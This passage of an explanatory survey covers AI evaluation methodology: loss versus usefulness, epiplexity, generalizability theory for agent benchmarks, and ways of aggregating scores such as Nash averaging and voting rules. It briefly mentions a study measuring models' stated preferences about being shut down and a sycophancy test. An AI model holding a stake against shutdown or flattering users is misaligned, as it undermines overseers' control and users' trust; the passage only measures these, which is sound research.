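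But some mismatches have causes other than noise. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that loss on text from a set of tasks correlated strongly with accuracy on other tasks. The average loss over the parts of a general training corpus correlated much less strongly. Of those parts, ordinary web text was the most informative. These results agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that the text has to match the tasks.

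Continued training can also lower the loss while making a model less useful. In the clearest example, *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity and then fine-tuned them for particular tasks. For one model, further training reduced the loss from 6.214 to 6.079, but average performance after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model lost about two points in the same way and got worse on 16 of 23 tasks, so the decline didn't come from one unusual test. These results rule out a general law that lower loss means better performance, though they don't establish whether language models of current size behave the same way.

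### Bits that matter

Predictive loss weights every bit equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose two models predict a medical note of 1,000 characters in which one digit gives the dose of a drug. Model A gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, and model B gives it 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits. If B's loss is 0.01 bits lower than A's on each of the other 999 characters, its total loss is about one bit lower, even though it would almost never write the correct dose.

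A tester could give the dose more weight, but would then have to decide how much every other character matters too. The measure would lose its main advantage, which is that nobody needs to write or mark questions.

Improvements in loss are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary text. If a corpus has an entropy of 0.60 bits per character, a model whose loss falls from 0.70 to 0.65 has removed half of the avoidable loss. If the entropy is 0.20, the same improvement has removed only a tenth, and much more is left to learn.

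### Instructions, reasoning and tools

Most people use models that have been trained further from a base model, which changes the predictions. A model trained to answer questions gives more probability to text in which an answer follows a question, so it may assign lower probabilities to arbitrary web pages than its base model did, while being much more useful. Huang and colleagues excluded such models because they are no longer general-purpose compressors.

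A base model's loss can also fail to predict the finished model's results. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared base models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Models with lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse. Loss on a corpus measures how well a model predicts now and doesn't reliably show how well it will adapt to further training.

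Models that reason at length before answering raise another problem, because loss is usually calculated from the probabilities a model gives for the next token without reasoning first. A tester could let the model reason before predicting each token, but that would take an enormous amount of computation, and the loss would then depend on how much reasoning the tester allowed.

It isn't clear what the loss would measure for agents with tools. If the agent can search the internet, it may find the test text and predict it perfectly. In a task such as running a shop, the agent's actions determine what happens next, so there is no fixed text for every agent to predict. A tester could record how a person ran the shop and measure how well the agent predicts that person's actions, but an agent with a better plan would score worse for departing from the record.

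### Text the model has seen

A model that has memorised a text can compress it very well, so the test text has to be new to the model. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorisation may partly explain its 8.3% result on the Wikipedia file. Its results on images and speech are better evidence of general prediction, although Delétang and colleagues can't completely rule out that some websites in its training data contained images or speech encoded as text.

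Fresh text solves this temporarily. Huang and colleagues used text from June to October 2023, and Xuyang and colleagues also removed near-duplicates of older code. Developers may have trained later models on the same text, so each new comparison needs a new corpus. Collecting one is still easier than writing a new benchmark, and Huang and colleagues found that about 3 million characters were enough for a stable correlation.

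However, new text can favor more recently trained models. If a 2026 corpus discusses the events of 2025, a model trained in 2025 has an advantage over one trained in 2023, even if the older model reasons just as well. This advantage matters to someone who wants an up-to-date model, but it complicates comparisons of general ability across years.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes that models predict future changes to Wikipedia. The organisers would freeze the submitted models, give each the same computing budget and wait for people to edit the articles. Model size would no longer count, because nobody can store edits that don't yet exist. Entrants would receive the current champion's predictions, and a new model would get credit only for correcting the champion's mistakes. A strong model that made the same predictions as the champion would therefore get nothing.

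### Epiplexity

Loss measures how much of the data a model still can't predict, not how much the model had to learn to predict the rest. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two quantities for an observer with limited computing time.

They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit $T$, and choose the program $P^*$ with the shortest two-part code:

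$$P^*=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{P}\{\text{length}(P)+\text{expected bits to encode the data using }P\}.$$

The length of $P^*$ is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The remaining bits are its *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to that observer. Suppose the data are the later states of a simulated world, and there are three ways to predict them:

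| Method | Program length | Bits left to encode | Total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess blindly | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | little |
| Learn common patterns | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | moderate |
| Simulate every step | 500 | 0 | 500 | very long |

An observer with a moderate amount of time does best by learning the patterns, so the epiplexity is 200,000 bits. With unlimited time, the observer can simulate every step, and the epiplexity falls to 500 bits. This dependence on the observer's time is the main difference from Kolmogorov complexity, which puts no limit on running time and would be low for this data.

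Random data have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than blind guessing. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator also has almost none. A short program generates all of the output from a short secret starting value, but Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer who doesn't know that value and has a realistic time limit can extract almost no structure from the output.

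Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run as the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which roughly measures how much the network learned. For the network that averaged 4 bits per character on its first 100,000 characters and 2 bits on the rest, this area is 200,000 bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. They acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. They also have a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from text that another generates, but it is typically two to ten times slower.

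They tested the idea on cellular automata, which Hernández-Orallo also used to test his policies. Networks had to predict a row of cells after 48 updates. They learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, so both rules had little epiplexity. On rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, and their outputs take the same amount of computation to produce.

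A chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that models with a higher loss can learn more that is useful for other tasks, so comparing only losses can favor the less capable models. They trained one set of models on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second order makes the model work out how the players could have reached that position. It gave a higher loss and, with enough computing power, a higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained this way were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

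Among the natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these differences help explain why training on text gives models abilities that carry over to other fields, while training on images usually doesn't. The explanation fits the results, but three kinds of data are too few to separate the effect of epiplexity from that of the many other differences between text and images.

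Epiplexity is more useful for choosing training data than for ranking models, because a stronger observer doesn't always extract more of it. On another task with rule 54, epiplexity rose as the models received more computation. Beyond a certain point it dropped sharply, probably because a model that could work through the intermediate steps had learned the short exact method. That model predicted better despite its lower epiplexity.

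Epiplexity also counts every bit of structure equally, whatever it is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, because a model may have learned a lot that the task doesn't need.

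## Generalizing from sampled tasks to a domain

A tester who measures a model's loss on a corpus or accuracy on a benchmark usually wants to draw a conclusion about text or tasks that weren't in it. For example, someone who gives a model 50 programming problems wants to know how well it programs in general. Psychologists had the same difficulty with school and intelligence tests, and they developed a theory of how accurately a score on one set of questions estimates the score on all the questions the testers could have used.

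### Domain sampling

In the 1950s, the psychologist Robert Tryon treated a test as a random sample from a *domain*, the whole collection of questions that would measure the same thing. A test-taker's *domain score* is the average they would get on the whole collection. In the general formula, it is $C(p)$ with the domain as the task distribution. NIST's generalized accuracy is also a domain score.

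Suppose the domain scores of a group of models have a variance of 1, and a model's result on a single task differs from its domain score by an error with a variance of 5.29. Averaging over $n$ tasks divides the error variance by $n$, so the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between the models is

$$\frac{1}{1+5.29/n}.$$

This is 16% for one task, 65% for ten and 90% for fifty, and it approaches 100% as the number of tasks grows.

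That conclusion holds only if the tasks are the only part of the test that could have been different. An AI agent also needs a scaffold. A model that does well with one scaffold may do badly with another, and adding tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty this causes.

### Universe scores and facets

Lee Cronbach and colleagues extended the idea to several conditions at once in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), the founding book of *generalizability theory*. They call each testing condition that could have been different a *facet*. The *universe* is the set of all conditions the result is meant to generalize to, and a system's *universe score* is its average score over that set.

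The tester decides which facets belong to the universe. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) covers essays marked by people and AI systems. The researchers treated essay topics and markers as *random* facets, meaning samples from a larger set, because they wanted results that would hold for other topics and markers. They treated the type of marker, human or AI, as a *fixed* facet because they wanted separate results for those two types only.

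The next step is to split the variation in results into *variance components*. For agents, a result depends on the task, the model and the scaffold. Some tasks are harder for every model, some models do better on every task, and some scaffolds improve every model's results. Results also vary because of *interactions*, such as when a model is unusually good at one task or unusually bad with one scaffold. The remaining variation is the residual.

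Which components count as error depends on how the scores will be used. If every model attempts the same tasks, a hard task lowers all the models' scores together and doesn't change their ranking. The error for a ranking, called the *relative error*, therefore consists only of interactions that involve the model, plus the residual. A hard set of tasks can still affect whether a model passes a fixed mark, such as 80%, so the error for that use, called the *absolute error*, also includes task difficulty.

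The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in observed scores that reflects differences in universe score. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give this formula for ranking models when each one attempts $n_i$ tasks with each of $n_a$ scaffolds:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_a}}.$$

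Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{IM}$ the model-by-task interaction, $\sigma^2_{MA}$ the model-by-scaffold interaction and $\sigma^2_e$ the residual. Agents usually pass or fail a task, so the variances are on the *log-odds* scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of success, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. On that scale the residual is $\pi^2/3$ by convention, or about 3.29.

### Fifty tasks and two scaffolds

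If the variances are 1 for models, 2 for model-by-task, 0.5 for model-by-scaffold and 3.29 for the residual, a test with 50 tasks and two scaffolds has a relative error variance of $2/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100 = 0.323$ and a generalizability coefficient of $1/1.323$, or 0.76. If universe scores and errors are normally distributed, the test ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 84% of the time.

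A *decision study* uses the same variances to project how other designs would do, before anyone pays for them.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Model-by-task error | Model-by-scaffold error | Residual error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.033 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.80 |
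| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.81 |

Most of the error comes from using only two scaffolds, so even unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient to just 0.80. Adding two more scaffolds instead would raise it to 0.85. Without any extra runs, a tester could use 20 tasks and five scaffolds, which would give a higher coefficient than unlimited tasks with two scaffolds.

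The coefficient also depends on what the tester is ranking. With 50 tasks and a single scaffold, it is only 0.62 for the models. If the tester uses the same results to rank complete systems, each a model together with that scaffold, the coefficient is $1.5/1.606$, or 0.93. It is higher because a model's special advantage with the scaffold is now part of what the test is supposed to measure, so the 0.5 counts as signal instead of error.

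A benchmark's reliability also depends on the models being compared. If the weaker models drop out and the variance between the remaining models is 0.25, the original design's coefficient falls from 0.76 to 0.44, even though the test is unchanged. Benchmark builders therefore can't establish reliability once and treat it as fixed.

For absolute scores, suppose the variance is 6 for task difficulty, 0.6 for scaffolds and 1 for task-by-scaffold. These add $6/50 + 0.6/2 + 1/100 = 0.43$ to the error variance of the first design. The absolute version of the coefficient is then 0.57. The same test can therefore rank models fairly well but be unreliable for judging whether a model passes a fixed threshold.

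### Twenty-two agent benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied this to 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. Nearly all the attempts, 29,923, came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group at Princeton University. Their tasks include web browsing, customer service, programming and reproducing the results of scientific papers. The other 13 benchmarks came from the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks, and the researchers used them only to check the results on pooling.

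The leaderboard data cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks, with many gaps. Only nine models appear on every benchmark, and 11 of the scaffolds appear on just one. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that uses the shared models and scaffolds to link the benchmarks. They got these reliabilities:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Fixed systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
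|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
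| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks fixed systems reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994, but the coefficients for ranking the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841. At 0.148, the test would order two randomly chosen models correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The number of tasks in these benchmarks is a poor guide to their reliability. Online-Mind2Web and USACO have by far the most tasks, and both rank models badly. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and by less than 0.01 on four benchmarks. A developer who wants to know which model is best, rather than which combination of model and scaffold, should spend money on testing more scaffolds instead of adding tasks.

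However, the estimates for individual benchmarks are less certain than their three decimal places imply. On USACO, 13 models make up 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, at most two of the 24 models did. One or two models provide little evidence of how much scaffolds change the overall ranking, so the estimates must depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking when the same models attempt the same tasks. For Online-Mind2Web, this estimate is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

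So the general pattern is more secure than the order of the benchmarks in the table. Ranking fixed systems requires only enough tasks, which these benchmarks have. Ranking models also requires a reasonable variety of scaffolds, and two or three scaffolds provide little variety.

### Pooling benchmarks

A model can also have an advantage on one whole benchmark that it doesn't have on others. If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, that advantage is error too, and adding more tasks from the same benchmark won't remove it. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, and the chance of ordering two randomly chosen models correctly from 73% to 83%.

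The improvement comes from reducing the variance of models' benchmark-specific advantages. With one scaffold, this variance is about 0.57 for a single benchmark, and averaging over nine benchmarks reduces it to about 0.06. The variance between models is roughly 0.61 on the pooled data. Adding benchmarks does not reduce the model-by-scaffold interaction variance, which remains about 0.13.

Pooling can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. The researchers project that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, a saving of 83%. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark from the existing results, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. The top model was the same in only 83% of the draws, which might be too low for a buyer choosing one model.

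The result depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best of the nine benchmarks. Without it, the pooled signal falls below twice the error, so reliability drops below 0.67. Much of that benchmark's influence comes from a single scaffold built for it.

Some outside evidence suggests that the fitted model scores reflect more than the peculiarities of this leaderboard. They agreed with the rankings on four other agent benchmarks better than a simple average did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. Where an outside benchmark overlapped with one in the leaderboard, the researchers refitted the scores without the overlapping benchmark. But three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and although all four differences favored the fitted scores, none was clear enough to rule out chance.

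Absolute scores were much less reliable. On several benchmarks, their reliability stayed near zero even as the number of tasks grew, because the choice of scaffold shifts all the scores. Hardy and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard doesn't support reliable absolute scores. This is a problem for any policy that takes effect when a model reaches a stated percentage on an agent benchmark.

### Safety, preferences and a public leaderboard

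Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The composite safety score had a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That range includes both a useless score and a very good one. Gringras argues against using a score like this to decide whether to release a model. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether models have a general level of safety.

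The study also shows why interactions matter. A scaffold can have a large effect on a particular model, even though the choice of scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 percentage points worse on a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Llama 4 did 18.8 points better with the same scaffold on the same items. Effects in opposite directions largely cancel in an average over models, and they can reverse a ranking.

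Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to models' stated preferences, rather than their capability, on 15 matters such as being shut down or keeping their memories. Eight models answered five times in each of five prompt formats, but the main analysis included only five of the models because of gaps in the answers. The coefficient for a model's pattern of preferences was 0.348. Doubling the number of repetitions would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

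That projection assumes that new formats would differ from one another as much as the existing ones do. Two of the five existing formats gave nearly identical results (a correlation of 0.99) because one was a choice between two options and the other asked the model to predict that choice. A researcher who wrote 38 variations on a single format could learn very little more than from the first one alone.

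For ordinary language models, the *AI Cartography* study of the Open LLM Leaderboard gives a similar breakdown across six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues attribute 43% of the variance in scores to differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which don't affect a ranking. The model's submitter accounted for about 9%, more than twice the share for its architecture. When they ranked the models by an estimate of general ability instead of the published average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. A leaderboard like this can identify a group of strong models, but first place is weak evidence that a model is the best of them.

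### Tasks that nobody drew at random

All of these calculations treat tasks as a sample. In the 1960s, the psychologist Jane Loevinger objected that they aren't one. A pollster can draw names at random from a register of voters, but there is no register of possible test questions. People write the questions that occur to them.

Cronbach, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, replied that a universe can be specified without listing its tasks, as long as the description is clear enough for someone to tell whether a given task belongs. "Multiplications of two three-digit numbers" is clear enough, but "tasks that test reasoning" isn't, because two people could disagree about almost any example.

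This reply answers half of the objection. A clear specification defines the universe, so the universe score means something, but it doesn't show that the tasks in the test are typical of that universe. If a specification allows easy and hard tasks and the builders prefer hard ones, the average test score will be lower than the universe score, even if the specification is clear.

How the builders select tasks can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large pool of tasks, independently of each other. To make the benchmark hard, the builders remove every task that A solves. A now scores 0% and B scores about 50%. Adding more tasks filtered in the same way would make the estimated difference more precise, and a decision study would show excellent reliability.

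Real benchmarks use milder versions of this filter. The Harbor Index started with over 6,000 candidate tasks and kept 82 after selecting for difficulty and checking for errors. When Hardy and colleagues limited their analysis to benchmarks with more tasks in the index, the estimated reliability fell instead of rising, and they suspect that the non-random selection is partly responsible. The scaffolds aren't a random sample of what developers use either. Each benchmark in the main data set typically pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one made for that benchmark.

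Tests that generate tasks by computer can fully meet Loevinger's objection. Legg and Veness drew their programs at random from an exactly defined distribution, so the sampling theory applies to their test as written, but few people care how a system does on random BF programs. GDPval and similar tests use tasks from human work, which people care about more, but those tasks are not drawn at random from an exactly defined distribution.

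Without random sampling, a cautious tester can still use the theory's coefficient to estimate how well a ranking would hold up on new tasks written in the same way by the same kind of people. Extending that estimate to the domain named in the benchmark's title takes a separate argument, based on who wrote the tasks, what they left out and why. Hardy and colleagues also warn that generalizing to similar benchmark tasks doesn't establish that a benchmark represents real use.

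### Shared sources, related models and contamination

**Tasks with a common source.** The formula assumes that each task is drawn independently. Suppose the 50 tasks in the worked case come from five software projects, ten from each. Models differ in which projects they do well on, so of the model-by-task variance of 2, say 0.6 comes from the project and 1.4 from the individual task. The error from this source is then $0.6/5 + 1.4/50 = 0.148$ instead of 0.04, about the same as with 14 independent tasks, and the coefficient is 0.70 instead of 0.76.

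A tester who knows the sources can add them as a facet. This is harder when the connections between questions are hidden, as with the leftover correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues found some of these correlations between questions from different benchmarks, and pooling benchmarks helps less when their questions are correlated in this way.

Counting a leaderboard's many variants of the same base models as independent makes the estimated variance between models look more precise than it is. The agent data have a similar problem, because GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort count as two of the 54 models. Refitting the analysis without each model in turn hardly changed the results, which suggests that no single entry has much influence on them. Removing whole model families would be a better check, because removing one version of GPT-5 leaves the others in.

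**Contamination.** A model that has trained on the test questions scores too high, and this can make the scores look more reliable. Suppose contamination gives each model in the worked case a bonus that is the same on every task, is unrelated to the model's ability, and has a variance of 0.5 between models. Because the analysis can't separate the bonus from ability, the estimated variance between models is 1.5 and the coefficient is 0.82. The correct coefficient for ranking models by ability is $1/(1+0.5+0.323)$, or 0.55.

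If a developer has trained a model on a published benchmark, testing it on more questions from that benchmark does not remove the resulting increase in its score. New or private questions can reveal the increase, provided the tester treats the difference between old and new questions as a facet, meaning a separate source of variation in scores. Pooling several benchmarks helps if developers have trained on only one of them. If a developer has trained on all of them, the increase looks like general ability.

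### Reliable scores for the wrong domain

A low coefficient is a good reason to distrust a ranking. A test's correlation with anything outside it can't be expected to exceed the square root of its reliability, so the limit for a test with a coefficient of 0.148 is about 0.38. A high coefficient raises this limit but doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If an employer needs a model for coding and dialogue in equal measure, and ability at the two varies equally and independently between models, a perfectly reliable coding test would still explain only half of the variance in the combined ability the employer needs.

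The employer can't use the coefficient to detect missing kinds of tasks, because it is calculated for a universe of tasks that the tester has already chosen. If that universe contains only coding tasks, dialogue has a weight of zero, and the data don't include the relevant variance.

Trying to make a test more reliable can worsen its coverage of the domain. The easiest way to raise reliability is to keep only the tasks that separate current models most consistently. If models differ a lot in coding and little in dialogue, this removes dialogue tasks first, even though users may need dialogue just as much. A test builder should therefore decide what the test has to cover before looking at which tasks rank models most reliably.

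Agreement between measurements can mislead in the same way. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with trained human experts. Someone who treated the models as interchangeable raters would find them fairly consistent, but that consistency would not show that their ratings matched the experts'.

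The researchers also had estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. The models' ratings were often negatively related to learning, and models that agreed more with the experts did no better on this measure. Combining the models worsened the results, whether by requiring them all to agree or by giving more weight to those that scored higher on teaching benchmarks. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, and most of the rest was common to all the models.

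A weak relationship would be unsurprising, because estimates of learning are noisy and cover a year, while a transcript covers part of one lesson. Noise in the estimates could also shift the results for all 16 models in the same direction, since they rated the same lessons. The negative results are therefore less certain than the finding that the models share their errors. Averaging over more markers, a common remedy, would not fix these shared errors, because it removes only the errors that differ between markers.

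## Comparing systems without one fixed set of weights

An employer who knows how much coding and dialogue a job involves can weight a test accordingly. Readers of a public leaderboard have different needs, so no single set of weights suits them all. Several methods for comparing systems require less agreement about the weights. The scores below, for three new systems, show which comparisons each method can settle.

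| System | Coding | Dialogue | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

### Dominance

If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one, people can accept the ranking without agreeing on the weights.

But dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including all three pairs in the table. If two systems were equally likely to win each task, independently, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time on three tasks but only once in 512 times on ten. Dominance is more common than that in practice, because a strong model tends to do well on most tasks. Measurement error makes it harder to detect, though. If one system really is better on all 20 tasks of a test and has a 95% chance of scoring higher on each, it will score higher on all 20 only 36% of the time.

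Leike and Hutter proved that no system dominates another over all computable environments. Leaving out the complicated environments doesn't necessarily help, because the environments in their proof need only a finite number of states. The result also holds for much smaller classes that include those environments.

### A range of weights

A tester can also work out which weights put each system first. In the example, A beats C when coding has more than 40% of the weight, and B beats C when dialogue has more than 40%. A beats B when coding has more weight than dialogue. So C leads whenever coding and dialogue both have less than 40%. People who agree that both weights are below 40% can put C first without settling the exact weights.

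If every combination of weights is equally likely, A and B each lead in 34% of cases and C in 32%. C has the smallest share even though it leads at equal weights, by 0.63 to 0.60. If people agree that each group should have between 20% and 50% of the weight, C's share rises to 54%, and A's and B's fall to 23% each.

These shares depend on how the tester divides the tasks. If dialogue appears twice and all combinations of the four weights are equally likely, B's share rises from 34% to 62%. The 40% thresholds don't change, as long as they refer to the total weight on dialogue. The thresholds are therefore more useful to publish than the shares, although they become hard to read with dozens of tasks.

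Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, searched for the changes that would disturb a ranking the most. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task exactly as a lower weight would. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they kept at least half of each task's answers, so no task could count more than twice as much as another. They still found changes that reversed 13% of the pairs among 100 models and moved one model about 45 places. These are the worst cases they found, and a typical change of weights would disturb the ranking less.

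### Worst-case scoring

C has the highest minimum score, 0.60 against 0.40 for the other two. Ranking by the minimum keeps the choice of weights from hiding a system's worst result, but a single task can then determine a system's rank. If C's coding score fell to 0.39, C would come last, even with perfect scores on dialogue and research.

A compromise is to take each system's lowest weighted average within an agreed range of weights. If each group's weight can be anywhere from 20% to 50%, C gets 0.62 and A and B each get 0.53. If a broken grader then gave every system zero on dialogue, the plain minimum could no longer separate them, but this method still would, with 0.33 for A, 0.32 for C and 0.22 for B. However, the broken grader would make C lose its lead, and someone has to choose the range.

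### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) calculate the task weights from the systems' results. They imagine a game in which one player chooses a mix of systems to maximize the expected score and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. *Nash averaging* scores every system using the task weights from the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues set this up as a larger symmetric game, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an equivalent single game that is easier to follow.

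In the example, the equilibrium weights are 40% for coding, 40% for dialogue and 20% for research. All three systems then score 0.62.

If a tester lists dialogue twice, any split of its 40% weight between the two copies is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads the weight most evenly, so each copy gets 20% and the scores stay the same. They prove that exact copies of tasks or systems never affect the result. A near-copy can also be harmless. For example, if every system scored 0.01 lower on the second dialogue test, that test would get all of dialogue's 40% and the original would get none.

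The weights now depend on which systems take the test, although adding tasks this way seems to have no drawback except more computing time. Without B, research would have no weight, because the player choosing tasks could always do better with coding and dialogue. The method also gives all the weight to a task that every system fails, so all the systems tie at zero.

Small changes in results can also cause large changes in scores. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three competitors that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but also differ in overall strength. When that difference passes a certain point, all the weight jumps to the strongest competitor. A competitor that had been level with it then has a score equivalent to an 18% chance of beating it.

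Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one of the agents. The humans tied for first place. They concluded that AI agents at the time had appeared superhuman because the collection contained too many games that suited them. The tie is weak evidence of equal ability, because every agent with positive weight in the equilibrium must have the same score. But it does show that there was a mix of the 54 games on which no agent beat the humans.

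Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights. An employer whose work is 90% dialogue has no use for a score that gives dialogue a weight of 40%. Nash averaging assumes that an opponent chooses the tasks, instead of relying on a judgement about which tasks matter. That assumption fits security testing better than office work.

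### Clone-invariant ratings

A rating is *clone-invariant* if adding copies of tasks or systems doesn't change it. Nash averaging has this property for games in which two players have exactly opposed interests. Some evaluations aren't games of this kind, such as those in which one player picks the questions and two others pick models to answer them.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how the guarantee fails in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −12. In the most evenly spread equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and both actions are worth −1/12. Listing "straight" twice leaves the payoffs unchanged, but a driver who always goes straight can now divide that choice between two copies. The most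 evenly spread equilibria are then those in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. For the driver who swerves, "swerve" is now worth −1 and "straight" is worth −12.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers a rating that is clone-invariant for any number of players, whether or not their interests are opposed. It uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint random plan from which no player can expect to gain by committing in advance to a single action. There are usually many such plans, so the method selects the strictest, in which players have the least to gain from deviating. The ratings always exist, are unique and respect dominance, and linear programming can find them efficiently.

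Duplicates don't affect these ratings, so testers no longer have to look for them, but testers do have to accept that strategic play in an imagined game measures what matters. The ratings also don't cover dialogue if none of the tasks involve it.

### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

A tester can treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems, instead of adding up scores. In the example, C beats A on dialogue and research and beats B on coding and research, so it wins both contests by two votes to one. The sizes of the differences don't matter, so the scores don't need a common scale.

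But giving each task one vote is still a choice of weights. If dialogue appears twice, B and C tie at two votes each, and if it appears three times, B wins.

Voting can also fail to produce a consistent ranking. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, shown here with the systems renamed. The last column adds a fourth system, W, without changing the order of the other three.

| Number of tasks | Order, best first | Order with W added |
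|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Suppose that, across nine tasks, X beats Y on six, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. Ranking the systems by who wins the most tasks in each pair then produces a cycle. Win rates avoid the cycle, and X and Y tie with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons. But adding a fourth system, W, can break the tie, giving Y 19 wins in 27 comparisons and X only 16, even though the results between X and Y are unchanged.

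The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule escapes every problem of this kind. With three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet these conditions:

- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, so does the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

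*Intelligence via ultrafilters* uses the fact that Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters. If infinitely many environments serve as the voters, some rules meet all the theorem's conditions. Under such a rule, certain sets of environments are winning coalitions, and one system ranks above another if it does better in every environment in one of these sets. These rules provably exist, but nobody can write one down explicitly. No finite set of environments is a winning coalition, so no finite test can show which system ranks higher.

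### Diversity against stability

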